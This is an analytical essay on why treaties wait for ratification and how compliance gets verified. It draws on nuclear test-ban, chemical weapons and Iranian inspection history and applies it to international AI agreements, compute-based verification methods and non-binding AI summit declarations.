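On its own, a long delay should change an observer's expectations of compliance very little. The Basel study suggests that existing rules and capable regulators help to explain how long countries take. An observer can check both directly, and after doing so will learn little more from the length of the delay.

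Britain's slow ratification of the cybercrime convention shows that delay can be a misleading sign of a country's policy. Parliament had made hacking a crime in 1990, eleven years before the convention opened for signature, so the delay did not mean that Britain tolerated hacking.

Quick ratification of the AI convention would also be weaker evidence of readiness than acceptance of Article VIII. The IMF usually makes sure a country has removed most of its restrictions before encouraging it to accept. Nobody makes a similar check for the AI convention, so a signatory could ratify before setting up an oversight body or giving people a way to challenge decisions.

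A signatory that ratified next year without changing any laws might therefore be less likely to comply than Switzerland would be if it ratified in 2031. But the signatory's existing laws could already be good enough, so an observer would need to read them before judging it.

A delay is more worrying when the government does not explain it, as in the UK. A government that cannot find time to ratify may also be slow to fund a regulator or train officials. This is only a weak suspicion, though, because people who lose benefits through a faulty AI system will complain whether or not the country has ratified.

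Nobody will be able to test these expectations for years, because parties start reporting on what they have done only after the convention enters into force. Even then, with only a handful of parties, most of them similar European countries, it would be hard to separate the effect of delay from other differences between them. Counting the countries that have the required laws may not reveal much either, because the convention is so flexible that most parties will be able to say they have them. Better evidence would be whether people who challenge an AI decision get an explanation and a proper review.

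Delay could be a more serious sign under a future treaty that limited the most capable AI systems. A country that signed such a treaty and kept training larger models before ratifying might be using the delay to get ahead, or it might be waiting for proof that its rival had stopped. The length of the delay would be weaker evidence of its intentions than its conduct in the meantime, including whether it stayed within the proposed limits while its rival did.

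## What happens to verification while a treaty waits?

Governments can judge a rival's conduct before ratification only if they can observe it. A treaty's inspections usually can't help yet, because the right to inspect begins when the treaty enters into force. States have handled this in different ways. The United States put off ratifying one limit on nuclear tests until it had a better way to measure them. The signatories of the complete test ban built most of its monitoring network without waiting for ratification. Iran signed an agreement on wider inspections and allowed them without ratifying it, but twice stopped them.

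### The dispute over 150 kilotons

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to a yield, or energy release, of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation.

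Nobody could hide a test that large, because seismic stations all over the world would record it. The hard part was telling 150 kilotons from 200. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists did it. They averaged the size of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, *M*, and then worked back to the yield, *q*, from this equation:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

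The constants *A* and *B* came from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada. The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same yield.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small bias causes a large error. If *B* were 0.8 and analysts ignored a bias of 0.3, a 100-kiloton test would appear to be 237 kilotons. The Nevada formula had already given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965.

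Even with the right correction, yield estimates still had random error. In the 1980s American officials usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons meant the true yield was probably between 75 and 300. A country that always tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would seem to break it about half the time. About 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests after 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, as did a similar number of American tests when analysts used the same methods. The Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

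The treaty's original protocol offered a partial remedy. Each side would give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, which would help determine the bias correction. But the exchange was due only on ratification. The United States would not ratify because it could not measure Soviet tests well enough, yet it had to ratify to get the data that would improve its measurements. American officials had one good reason for caution, since the protocol gave them no independent way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported. The two sides exchanged data in 1988.

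Both houses of Congress pressed Reagan to seek ratification. The Senate voted 77 to 22 for a resolution in June 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Raps A-Test Resolution*, and the House of Representatives passed one in February 1986. In a letter published by the Reagan Library (1986), Reagan objected that the House wanted ratification "without needed verification improvements". A week later he offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that he would "be prepared to move forward on ratification" if they could agree on an effective verification system using a new on-site method, according to a statement also held by the Reagan Library (1986).

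The new method was called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and short-circuits the cable from one end. Engineers measure how fast the cable shortens to find the speed of the shock wave, then use that speed to calculate the yield. The American government put the method's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, which would narrow the range around an estimate of 150 kilotons to between 115 and 195. Many seismologists thought they could measure yields about as accurately from a distance once they had calibrated the Soviet site.

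American and Soviet scientists tried out the measurements together at nuclear tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan in 1988. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the joint work in Nevada as the start of official cooperation on verification between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990.

The protocols allowed each side to inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons and to measure the shock wave of any test above 50. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), these triggers were set far below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit to make cheating harder. To keep inspectors away, a cheat would now have to make a large test look like one of 35 kilotons, whereas before the protocols it only had to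 look like one just under 150. One way to hide a 300-kiloton test was to set it off in a huge underground cavity, which would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to the Arms Control Association.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was mostly a pretext for the 16-year wait. President Jimmy Carter had set the treaty aside because a fight over it in the Senate might have spoiled the chances of a complete test ban, while Reagan and Bush feared that ratifying it would lead to one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported further limits on testing, so this is partly an advocate's account. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had classified evidence, ruled out any major Soviet violation. But it also found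 that the government's inability to tell whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit was reason enough to negotiate new protocols.

The measurement problem was real, but solving it did not require 16 years, since the cable method dates from the mid-1970s. The politics changed in the late 1980s, when the Soviet government became willing to let Americans onto its test site and the US government no longer had reasons to refuse the result.

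The two countries carried out about 500 tests between 1976 and 1990 and said throughout that they were observing the limit. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so American inspectors never used their treaty rights at a Soviet explosion.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has much more intrusive inspections than the 1974 treaty, yet 193 states have joined it. Its inspectors visit weapons depots, destruction plants and ordinary chemical factories. A party can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory at short notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's Executive Council can stop it. Intrusive verification therefore does not have to deter states from ratifying. It helped that chemical companies, which had the most to lose if inspectors saw their trade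 secrets, took part in designing the rules.

The signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention began preparing for verification before it was ratified. By a separate resolution, they set up a Preparatory Commission, which first met in The Hague in February 1993, a month after the convention opened for signature. Its staff recruited and trained inspectors, chose equipment and drafted procedures. They had time to do this because the convention could not enter into force until at least two years after it opened for signature, however quickly states ratified it. Governments still had several disputes to settle when it took effect in April 1997, but the first inspectors were at work by June.

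While the Chemical Weapons Convention awaited ratification in the United States, senators had time to add demands. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, from the first attempt at ratification, recommended approval with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, the resolution that passed in April 1997 had 28 conditions, and the convention's supporters got five others removed that would have made ratification impossible. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out all 28, which he said covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern".

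Several of them limited how the inspections would work:

- No sample that inspectors took in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory for analysis, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*.
- The government could give the inspectors' organisation intelligence only under strict procedures to protect its sources.
- It could not pay for new research intended mainly to improve the organisation's inspections without first agreeing how to share the cost.
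- If the owner of a site refused to admit inspectors, officials would need a search warrant.

The resolution also shows that senators expected little from verification. The U.S. Senate (1997) recorded its concern about the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance, and asked for briefings at least four times a year. Low confidence had been the stated reason for not ratifying the 1974 test limit, but this time 74 senators accepted it.

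One difference was that the United States faced a deadline. The convention was about to enter into force, and unless the United States ratified it first, the country would have no seat on the Executive Council and no citizens among the inspectors. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1997) called the deadline artificial, but it was legally real, since other states' ratifications had set the date.

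The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception. Inspections of American chemical companies had to wait for this law and its regulations, so they began only in 2000, three years after ratification. The American restrictions also set a precedent. A government with something to hide could cite the American ban on taking samples out of the country when it refused to let its own samples leave.

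### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. Its signatories set up a preparatory body, the CTBTO, in November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The CTBTO now has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026).

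Most of the network the treaty calls for is running. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the position at the end of that year:

| Type of station | What it picks up | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |
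| Total | | 293 | 321 |

Fourteen of the 16 planned laboratories are also certified, so 307 of 337 facilities meet the treaty's standards. Work had not started on 13 stations.

The CTBTO's monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. It can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, according to a February statement by the CTBTO (2026). The organisation sends its data to every signatory, including those that have not ratified, and can report the time, place and size of a suspicious event within hours. The United States and China already get most of the information they would receive as parties, so they have one less reason to ratify.

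States cannot request an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until it enters into force. This limit mattered in February 2026, when the American government accused China of having carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw put the magnitude of the event at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied the accusation, as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported.

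The network had recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, both far below the 500-tonne level. The CTBTO (2026) said it could not confidently determine their cause from those data alone. The treaty has procedures for settling such a dispute, but nobody can use them yet.

Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council, a much harder requirement to meet than the one for a chemical weapons challenge inspection. Delay would also make evidence harder to find. Argon-37, one of the gases that inspectors look for, loses half its radioactivity every five weeks, so an inspection in 2026 would have found almost none left from a nuclear test in 2020.

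For now the CTBTO can only practise inspections. It planned an exercise in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The previous two were in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Such exercises can show whether the equipment works and the teams know their jobs, but they are a poor test of what happens when the host does not want to be inspected.

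The long wait is also becoming expensive. Some stations have equipment that is past its useful life, and the CTBTO warns that it is "not viable" to keep running it. The signatories nonetheless froze the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, a cut after inflation. Only 42 of the 89 countries that host facilities have an agreement in force that exempts the CTBTO from taxes and customs duties, among other privileges. The network does have some support for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, as 22 countries have signed agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings.

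### Iran's two trial periods

Iran went further than the test ban's signatories by letting inspectors use powers from an agreement it had not ratified. Like most countries, it has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which inspectors check the nuclear material the government declares. The agreement it had not ratified, the Additional Protocol, helps inspectors look for what a government has not declared. A country that applies it must report on activities such as making centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and let inspectors into more locations, often with 24 hours' notice.

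An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and promised to act as if it were in force. Inspectors could then visit centrifuge workshops and take samples at places the ordinary safeguards agreement did not cover. On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol two days later. By late 2007 the agency was warning that its knowledge of Iran's current programme was shrinking.

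The second period began in January 2016, under the nuclear deal Iran had made with six powers the year before. Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally and to seek parliament's approval for ratification by October 2023, but it never did seek that approval. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless other countries lifted sanctions. The government stopped on 23 February 2021, after giving the IAEA eight days' notice.

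The second period produced evidence that Iran could not take back. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at an undeclared site in Tehran in 2019 and at two other undeclared sites in 2020, and found uranium particles at all three. In 2025 the IAEA drew on such findings when it concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

The agency soon lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and where it kept them. For a time Iran let the cameras keep recording but withheld the footage, and in 2022 it removed many of the cameras. Such a gap in the records is hard to fill, because returning inspectors cannot tell how many machines left a factory while they were away.

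Ratification would have made Iran's withdrawal of access a breach of a binding agreement, but might not have prevented it. In 2003 Iran also accepted a rule requiring it to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. Iran suspended that rule in 2007, although the agency considers it binding and says no country can suspend it alone.

### What could anyone verify about AI?

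Once the Council of Europe's AI convention is in force, readers of the parties' reports will be able to check whether a country has the laws it describes and whether its oversight body exists, has staff and answers complaints. Campaign groups could point out what a government omits. But nobody will be able to demand the test results for a particular welfare system, and the reports will contain almost nothing about how much computing power a company has or which models it is training, because the convention was not designed for that.

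An agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would need much stronger checks. Researchers have mostly focused on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity.

Counting chips gives a rough ceiling on what their owner could have trained. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. Inspectors who knew the number of chips could therefore rule out some violations without seeing any code, though they still wouldn't know what the chips were being used for.

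Several proposals try to close that gap. In one, inspectors check a sample of the work:

1. The data centre records what its chips are doing and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of the records, which makes later changes detectable.
2. Its owner declares what the work was, such as training a small model or serving customers.
3. Inspectors pick short stretches of the records at random.
4. A separate computer that both sides trust repeats the work and compares the results with the records.

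This would be hard to cheat if inspectors knew about all the chips. But large AI computations do not always give identical results when repeated, and companies would have to be sure that the trusted computer could not leak their models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The authors expect that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but caution that many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent. Another 2025 proposal, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", would put each chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a secure processor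 that could block work that breaks the agreed rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to put clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored sites. With limits this low, inspectors would have to find small groups of chips as well as giant data centres, which would make verification much harder.

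The table gives a rough assessment of how ready the main methods are and how much states could do before ratifying an agreement.

| Method | What it would check | Readiness | Before ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and satellite images | Where the largest data centres are | Usable now | States could start voluntarily |
| Chip location checks | Whether chips are where their owners say | Early products | National law or export rules could require them |
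| Monitors on data centre networks | Whether many chips are working on one training run | Mostly research | States could build and test them, but need consent to install them abroad |
| Repeating samples of the work | Whether declared work is genuine | Small-scale research | Joint trials are possible |
| Secure chips or enclosures | Whether chips obey agreed limits | Mostly designs | Manufacturers could develop them |
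| Inspections and staff interviews | Whether declarations are complete | Familiar from arms control, untried for AI | Inspectors could train, but have no right of access |

Location checks are advancing fastest because they can also help stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China, which American politicians want to do. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software to help customers locate their chips.

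Secure hardware may be the furthest from ready. In October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access, which the owner of a data centre always has. Hardware used to verify a treaty would have to withstand governments with far larger budgets.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones was. It recommends developing secure ways to inspect hardware and starting an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close the gaps quickly if they later find the political will. The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network is a good model for starting early, except that its stations can detect tests from other countries,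 while many AI monitors would have to be inside the data centres.

States could still learn a lot from an equivalent of the 1988 nuclear experiment. For example, American and Chinese engineers might jointly monitor a harmless training run of known size and check whether their instruments measure its size correctly. Neither country would have to ratify anything or expose its best models.

A government could also volunteer evidence about itself. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposes this approach, called demonstrative verification, for nuclear weapons and activities in space. The state would need to follow a detailed protocol and rely on open data instead of intelligence estimates, and might invite independent observers, according to the summary in *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. For AI, a state might open a data centre to show that no banned training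 run was taking place there. This would not reveal whether the state had a second, secret data centre, so the method would work best once others had a reasonable idea of how many chips the country owned.

### Should verification or commitment come first?

Reagan held that a state should not bind itself to a limit it cannot check. The argument is strongest where a country could gain a lot by cheating before anyone noticed. A country could not gain much that way under the 150-kiloton limit. American experts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they could think of no reason for the Soviet Union to exceed it slightly. A few months of secret AI training might be worth far more, particularly if the resulting model could speed up the development of the next one. A government that kept its promise could fall behind before it had any proof that its rival had broken its own.

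If ratification waits for good verification, a treaty's opponents can always ask for better. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Allan Krass found that the most serious problems in verification were political. He pointed out that political progress, unlike a technical solution, can be reversed almost overnight. The test ban fits his account well, since better monitoring has not brought American ratification any closer.

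The opposite view is that governments pay for verification only after they have committed to something. Few would have contributed to the $130 million a year spent on detecting nuclear tests without a treaty that listed the stations to build. The training of chemical weapons inspectors also depended on a treaty that states had already signed. In both cases signature was enough to start the work, and states that had not ratified helped to pay for it. An AI treaty could likewise create a preparatory commission on the day it opened for signature, with a budget and a list of equipment to develop.

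No treaty text yet sets out how to verify commitments on AI, so somebody has to pay for the early research without one. Export controls will probably lead chipmakers and governments to fund checks on where chips are located. They have much less reason to develop a trusted computer for rerunning a rival's computations, because it would be of little use outside an agreement.

A staged treaty could combine the two views. In the 1980s some American experts suggested starting with a limit on nuclear tests that existing instruments could verify, building a network good enough for a lower limit, and reducing the limit once the network was shown to work. The AI version might begin with declarations of the largest data centres and move on to limits on training as monitoring improved. But unlike a limit on explosive yield, a limit on computing power would become less effective over time, because better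 algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same computing power. Monitoring could easily take ten years to mature, and by then the models that the treaty was meant to prevent might need too few chips for anyone to find.

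## Do non-binding AI commitments avoid the problem?

Governments have made most of their international commitments on AI in political declarations, which no parliament has to ratify. Between February 2023 and February 2026 they endorsed nine of these at or around the main summits on AI safety and military AI. Without ratification to wait for, governments could start work the next day, and sometimes they did. But the promises they kept quickly were mostly to write reports and set up offices. They have made almost no progress on a promise to agree on limits for risky AI models.

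### Why governments choose informal agreements

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives four main reasons governments prefer informal agreements to treaties. They may want to keep a pledge out of public view, avoid a fight over ratification, reach a deal quickly, or stay free to change it later. Informal agreements can still cover extremely serious subjects. One ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy's brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The missiles were gone within six months. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate and would have shown the rest of NATO what Kennedy had conceded.

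The drawback of informal promises is that it is harder to tell what they commit a country to. Officials in the Reagan administration argued for about a year over the American promise not to undercut the unratified SALT II treaty. Lipson notes that when Reagan finally confirmed the promise, he still did not make clear which parts of the treaty the United States would observe.

Political scientists who study "soft law" compare agreements by their legal force, how precise their commitments are, and how much power they give an outside body to interpret or enforce them. The AI convention is binding but vague, and has no court. A declaration could include exact figures and outside checks without being legally binding. Softer commitments make most sense when governments are unsure what they will want in a few years, as is largely the case with AI.

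Treaties have advantages that help explain why governments still use them. A state that breaks one risks its reputation and may face retaliation, even if no court is likely to hear the case. Domestic courts can sometimes enforce treaties. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides published by the Council of Europe, adds that states may choose a binding agreement to signal their commitment.

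The signal from ratification matters most when some governments want to cooperate and others would rather cheat. Verdier argues in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that the effort of negotiating and ratifying a treaty helps distinguish the two, and that informal agreements don't provide this information. Suppose half of all governments are cooperative, and that 90% of those would get a treaty through parliament, compared with 30% of the rest. Ratification would then raise the chance that a partner is cooperative from 50% to 75%. If every government would endorse a non-binding declaration, endorsement would leave the chance at 50%.

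Verdier's solution is for countries to drop partners that let them down and work with others. A small group of government laboratories could do that with AI testing. But this solution would not work for an agreement whose purpose is to restrain a rival.

Commitments that skip ratification can also escape scrutiny. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) found that the American government had not traditionally collected its non-binding agreements in one place or systematically reported them to Congress. A law passed in December 2022 requires the government to report the more important ones, but substantial gaps remain.

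### What followed the AI summits

| Date | Text | Endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement | 61 countries and regional blocs | US, UK |
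| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations, 91 three days later | None of the major AI powers |

The Bletchley Declaration came from a summit in England on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria were among those that endorsed it. The UK government (2023) announced that the endorsers had agreed on a shared understanding of the risks and on the need to work together, but they accepted no specific limits.

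Some of the practical work began at once. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international scientific report, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

In Seoul, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU agreed to launch a network of safety institutes (*10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, Computer Weekly, 2024). The network first met that November in San Francisco. Its members have since tested models together, and it continued after the American government changed. In October 2026 a European commissioner listed it among the existing forums for international discussion of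 AI, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

The next day, ministers made a harder promise, to work out together when the risks from an AI model become unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Compared with Bletchley's endorsers, the list in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) adds Mexico and New Zealand but lacks Brazil, China and Ireland.

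Governments hoped to have proposals on these thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one contains any, so the promise was still unmet after 21 months, which is longer than the EU took to ratify the AI convention.

The Paris statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, but the United States and the UK declined to sign even that. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit about "excessive regulation", DW (2025) reported. The UK declined for nearly the opposite reason. A spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.

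Both countries had signed a treaty, the AI convention, only five months earlier. Governments evidently care what they endorse, even when it has no legal force. In the American case, though, the election in between probably mattered far more than the legal form of either text.

The United States, the UK and China all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. So did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, according to the published list (AI Impact Summit, 2026). The declaration was easy to endorse because it commits them to little. They "take note" of voluntary initiatives six times, and the word "risk" does not appear. Their clearest promise is to "work to foster shared understanding" while respecting national sovereignty.

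Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the New Delhi Declaration included no concrete commitments. That makes it almost impossible to judge whether governments follow through, because it is hard to think of anything they could do that would break the declaration. Joining was quick, with Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signing up within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

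### Declarations on military AI

The AI convention excludes defence, so political declarations are the main international commitments specifically on military AI. Support for them has shrunk:

- In February 2023 about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action on responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague.
- The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit. Almost 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. They promised, among other things, to test military AI systems and to be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.
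- About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but declined.
- Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its list of principles. The United States and China both declined.

Governments can easily revise a political text, whether to update it or to weaken it. The first version of the American declaration, for example, called on states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By November 2023, when other countries joined, the United States had removed that clause, and no parliament had to approve the change.

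The nuclear promise reappeared in the Seoul blueprint. China declined to endorse the blueprint, but two months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and their agreement fits Lipson's description of an informal promise rather well.

There is little public evidence that any of these texts changed what armed forces do. Endorsers of the American declaration met in March 2024 and formed working groups. They also promised to publish information about how they were carrying out the declaration, but each country decides what is appropriate to publish.

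### How well do companies and governments keep voluntary promises?

The most detailed scores are for companies, whose pledges are separate from those of states. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They wrote a marking scheme for each commitment and based the scores on the companies' public disclosures.

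The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average across all 16 was 17%, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good security that it prefers not to describe. But outsiders cannot rely on a promise if they can't tell whether the company is keeping it.

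Companies made more specific pledges at the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, later joined by four more, promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks before the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. All 12 were among the 20 signatories.

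A company can also publish a framework and then fail to follow it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing a model before publishing details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Because the pledge was non-binding, the parliamentarians could do little beyond criticizing the company.

At New Delhi, companies promised to study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Governments would find that information useful, but collecting it does not restrict what a company can build.

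For states, the nearest equivalent comes from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which tracks whether members of the G20, a forum of large economies, keep their promises from each summit. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) covers the 13 months after that summit and includes a commitment on AI. The group gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none, then averages the scores. If ten members complied fully, eight partly and two not at all, the average would be +0.4, which the group would convert to 70%.

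This method measures whether governments acted in line with a promise, but it cannot show whether the promise caused them to act. Vaguely worded promises are also easier to meet. At the 2023 summit, G20 leaders promised an approach to AI that favoured innovation and took account of risks. Almost any AI policy could count towards that, so a high score would be weak evidence that the promise had any effect.

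### The Manchester Compact and a nuclear-style treaty

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would try to get the G20 to agree during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
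3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already called for a global compact with human oversight and restrictions on deepfakes (Outlook India, *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*).

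The British government has not announced whether the compact would be legally binding. The G20 normally works through political declarations, so the compact is more likely to be one of those. Members would not have to ratify it, but they would still have to agree on it, which could take a year. Burnham warned that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

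Agreement will be difficult because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia. In September 2026, under the American presidency, the G20 produced a very different text, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Moving from that to independent checks on American companies within about a year would be very hard.

Britain would also need the legal powers to keep its own promise. A government can run a testing institute without new powers, but it cannot force a company to report incidents or admit outside experts unless the law allows it. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants the international agreement to come before a British AI law, so Britain might endorse a compact with compulsory elements in 2027 before starting work on the bill.

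The European Parliament favours something closer to a treaty. On 12 November 2026, it called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

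The vote does not start negotiations, which would require a proposal from the Commission and a decision by the member states' ministers. Most of the resolution was about AI in European politics and public administration. An agreement that copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bring back the gap between signing and ratifying, but it would give inspectors a legal right of access, which no summit declaration on AI has done.

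### Does the delay disappear or move?

Declarations do remove one cause of delay. Britain could open its institute and join the network without waiting for Switzerland to finish a consultation or the U.S. Senate to schedule a vote. Ratification would mostly add delay when a promise needs only money and willing officials.

When a commitment requires a new law, making it non-binding mostly moves the delay to after the commitment is made. Switzerland endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts, but it is still drafting the law it needs to ratify the AI convention. If it had promised the same changes in a declaration, its officials would still have to draft that law, but the government could take credit first and leave the law until later.

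This kind of delay is also harder to see. Anyone can look up which signatories have not ratified the AI convention, but there is no official register of which governments have acted on the Seoul statement. A minister can truthfully say the country has joined an international commitment, and a journalist would need days to find out what came of it.

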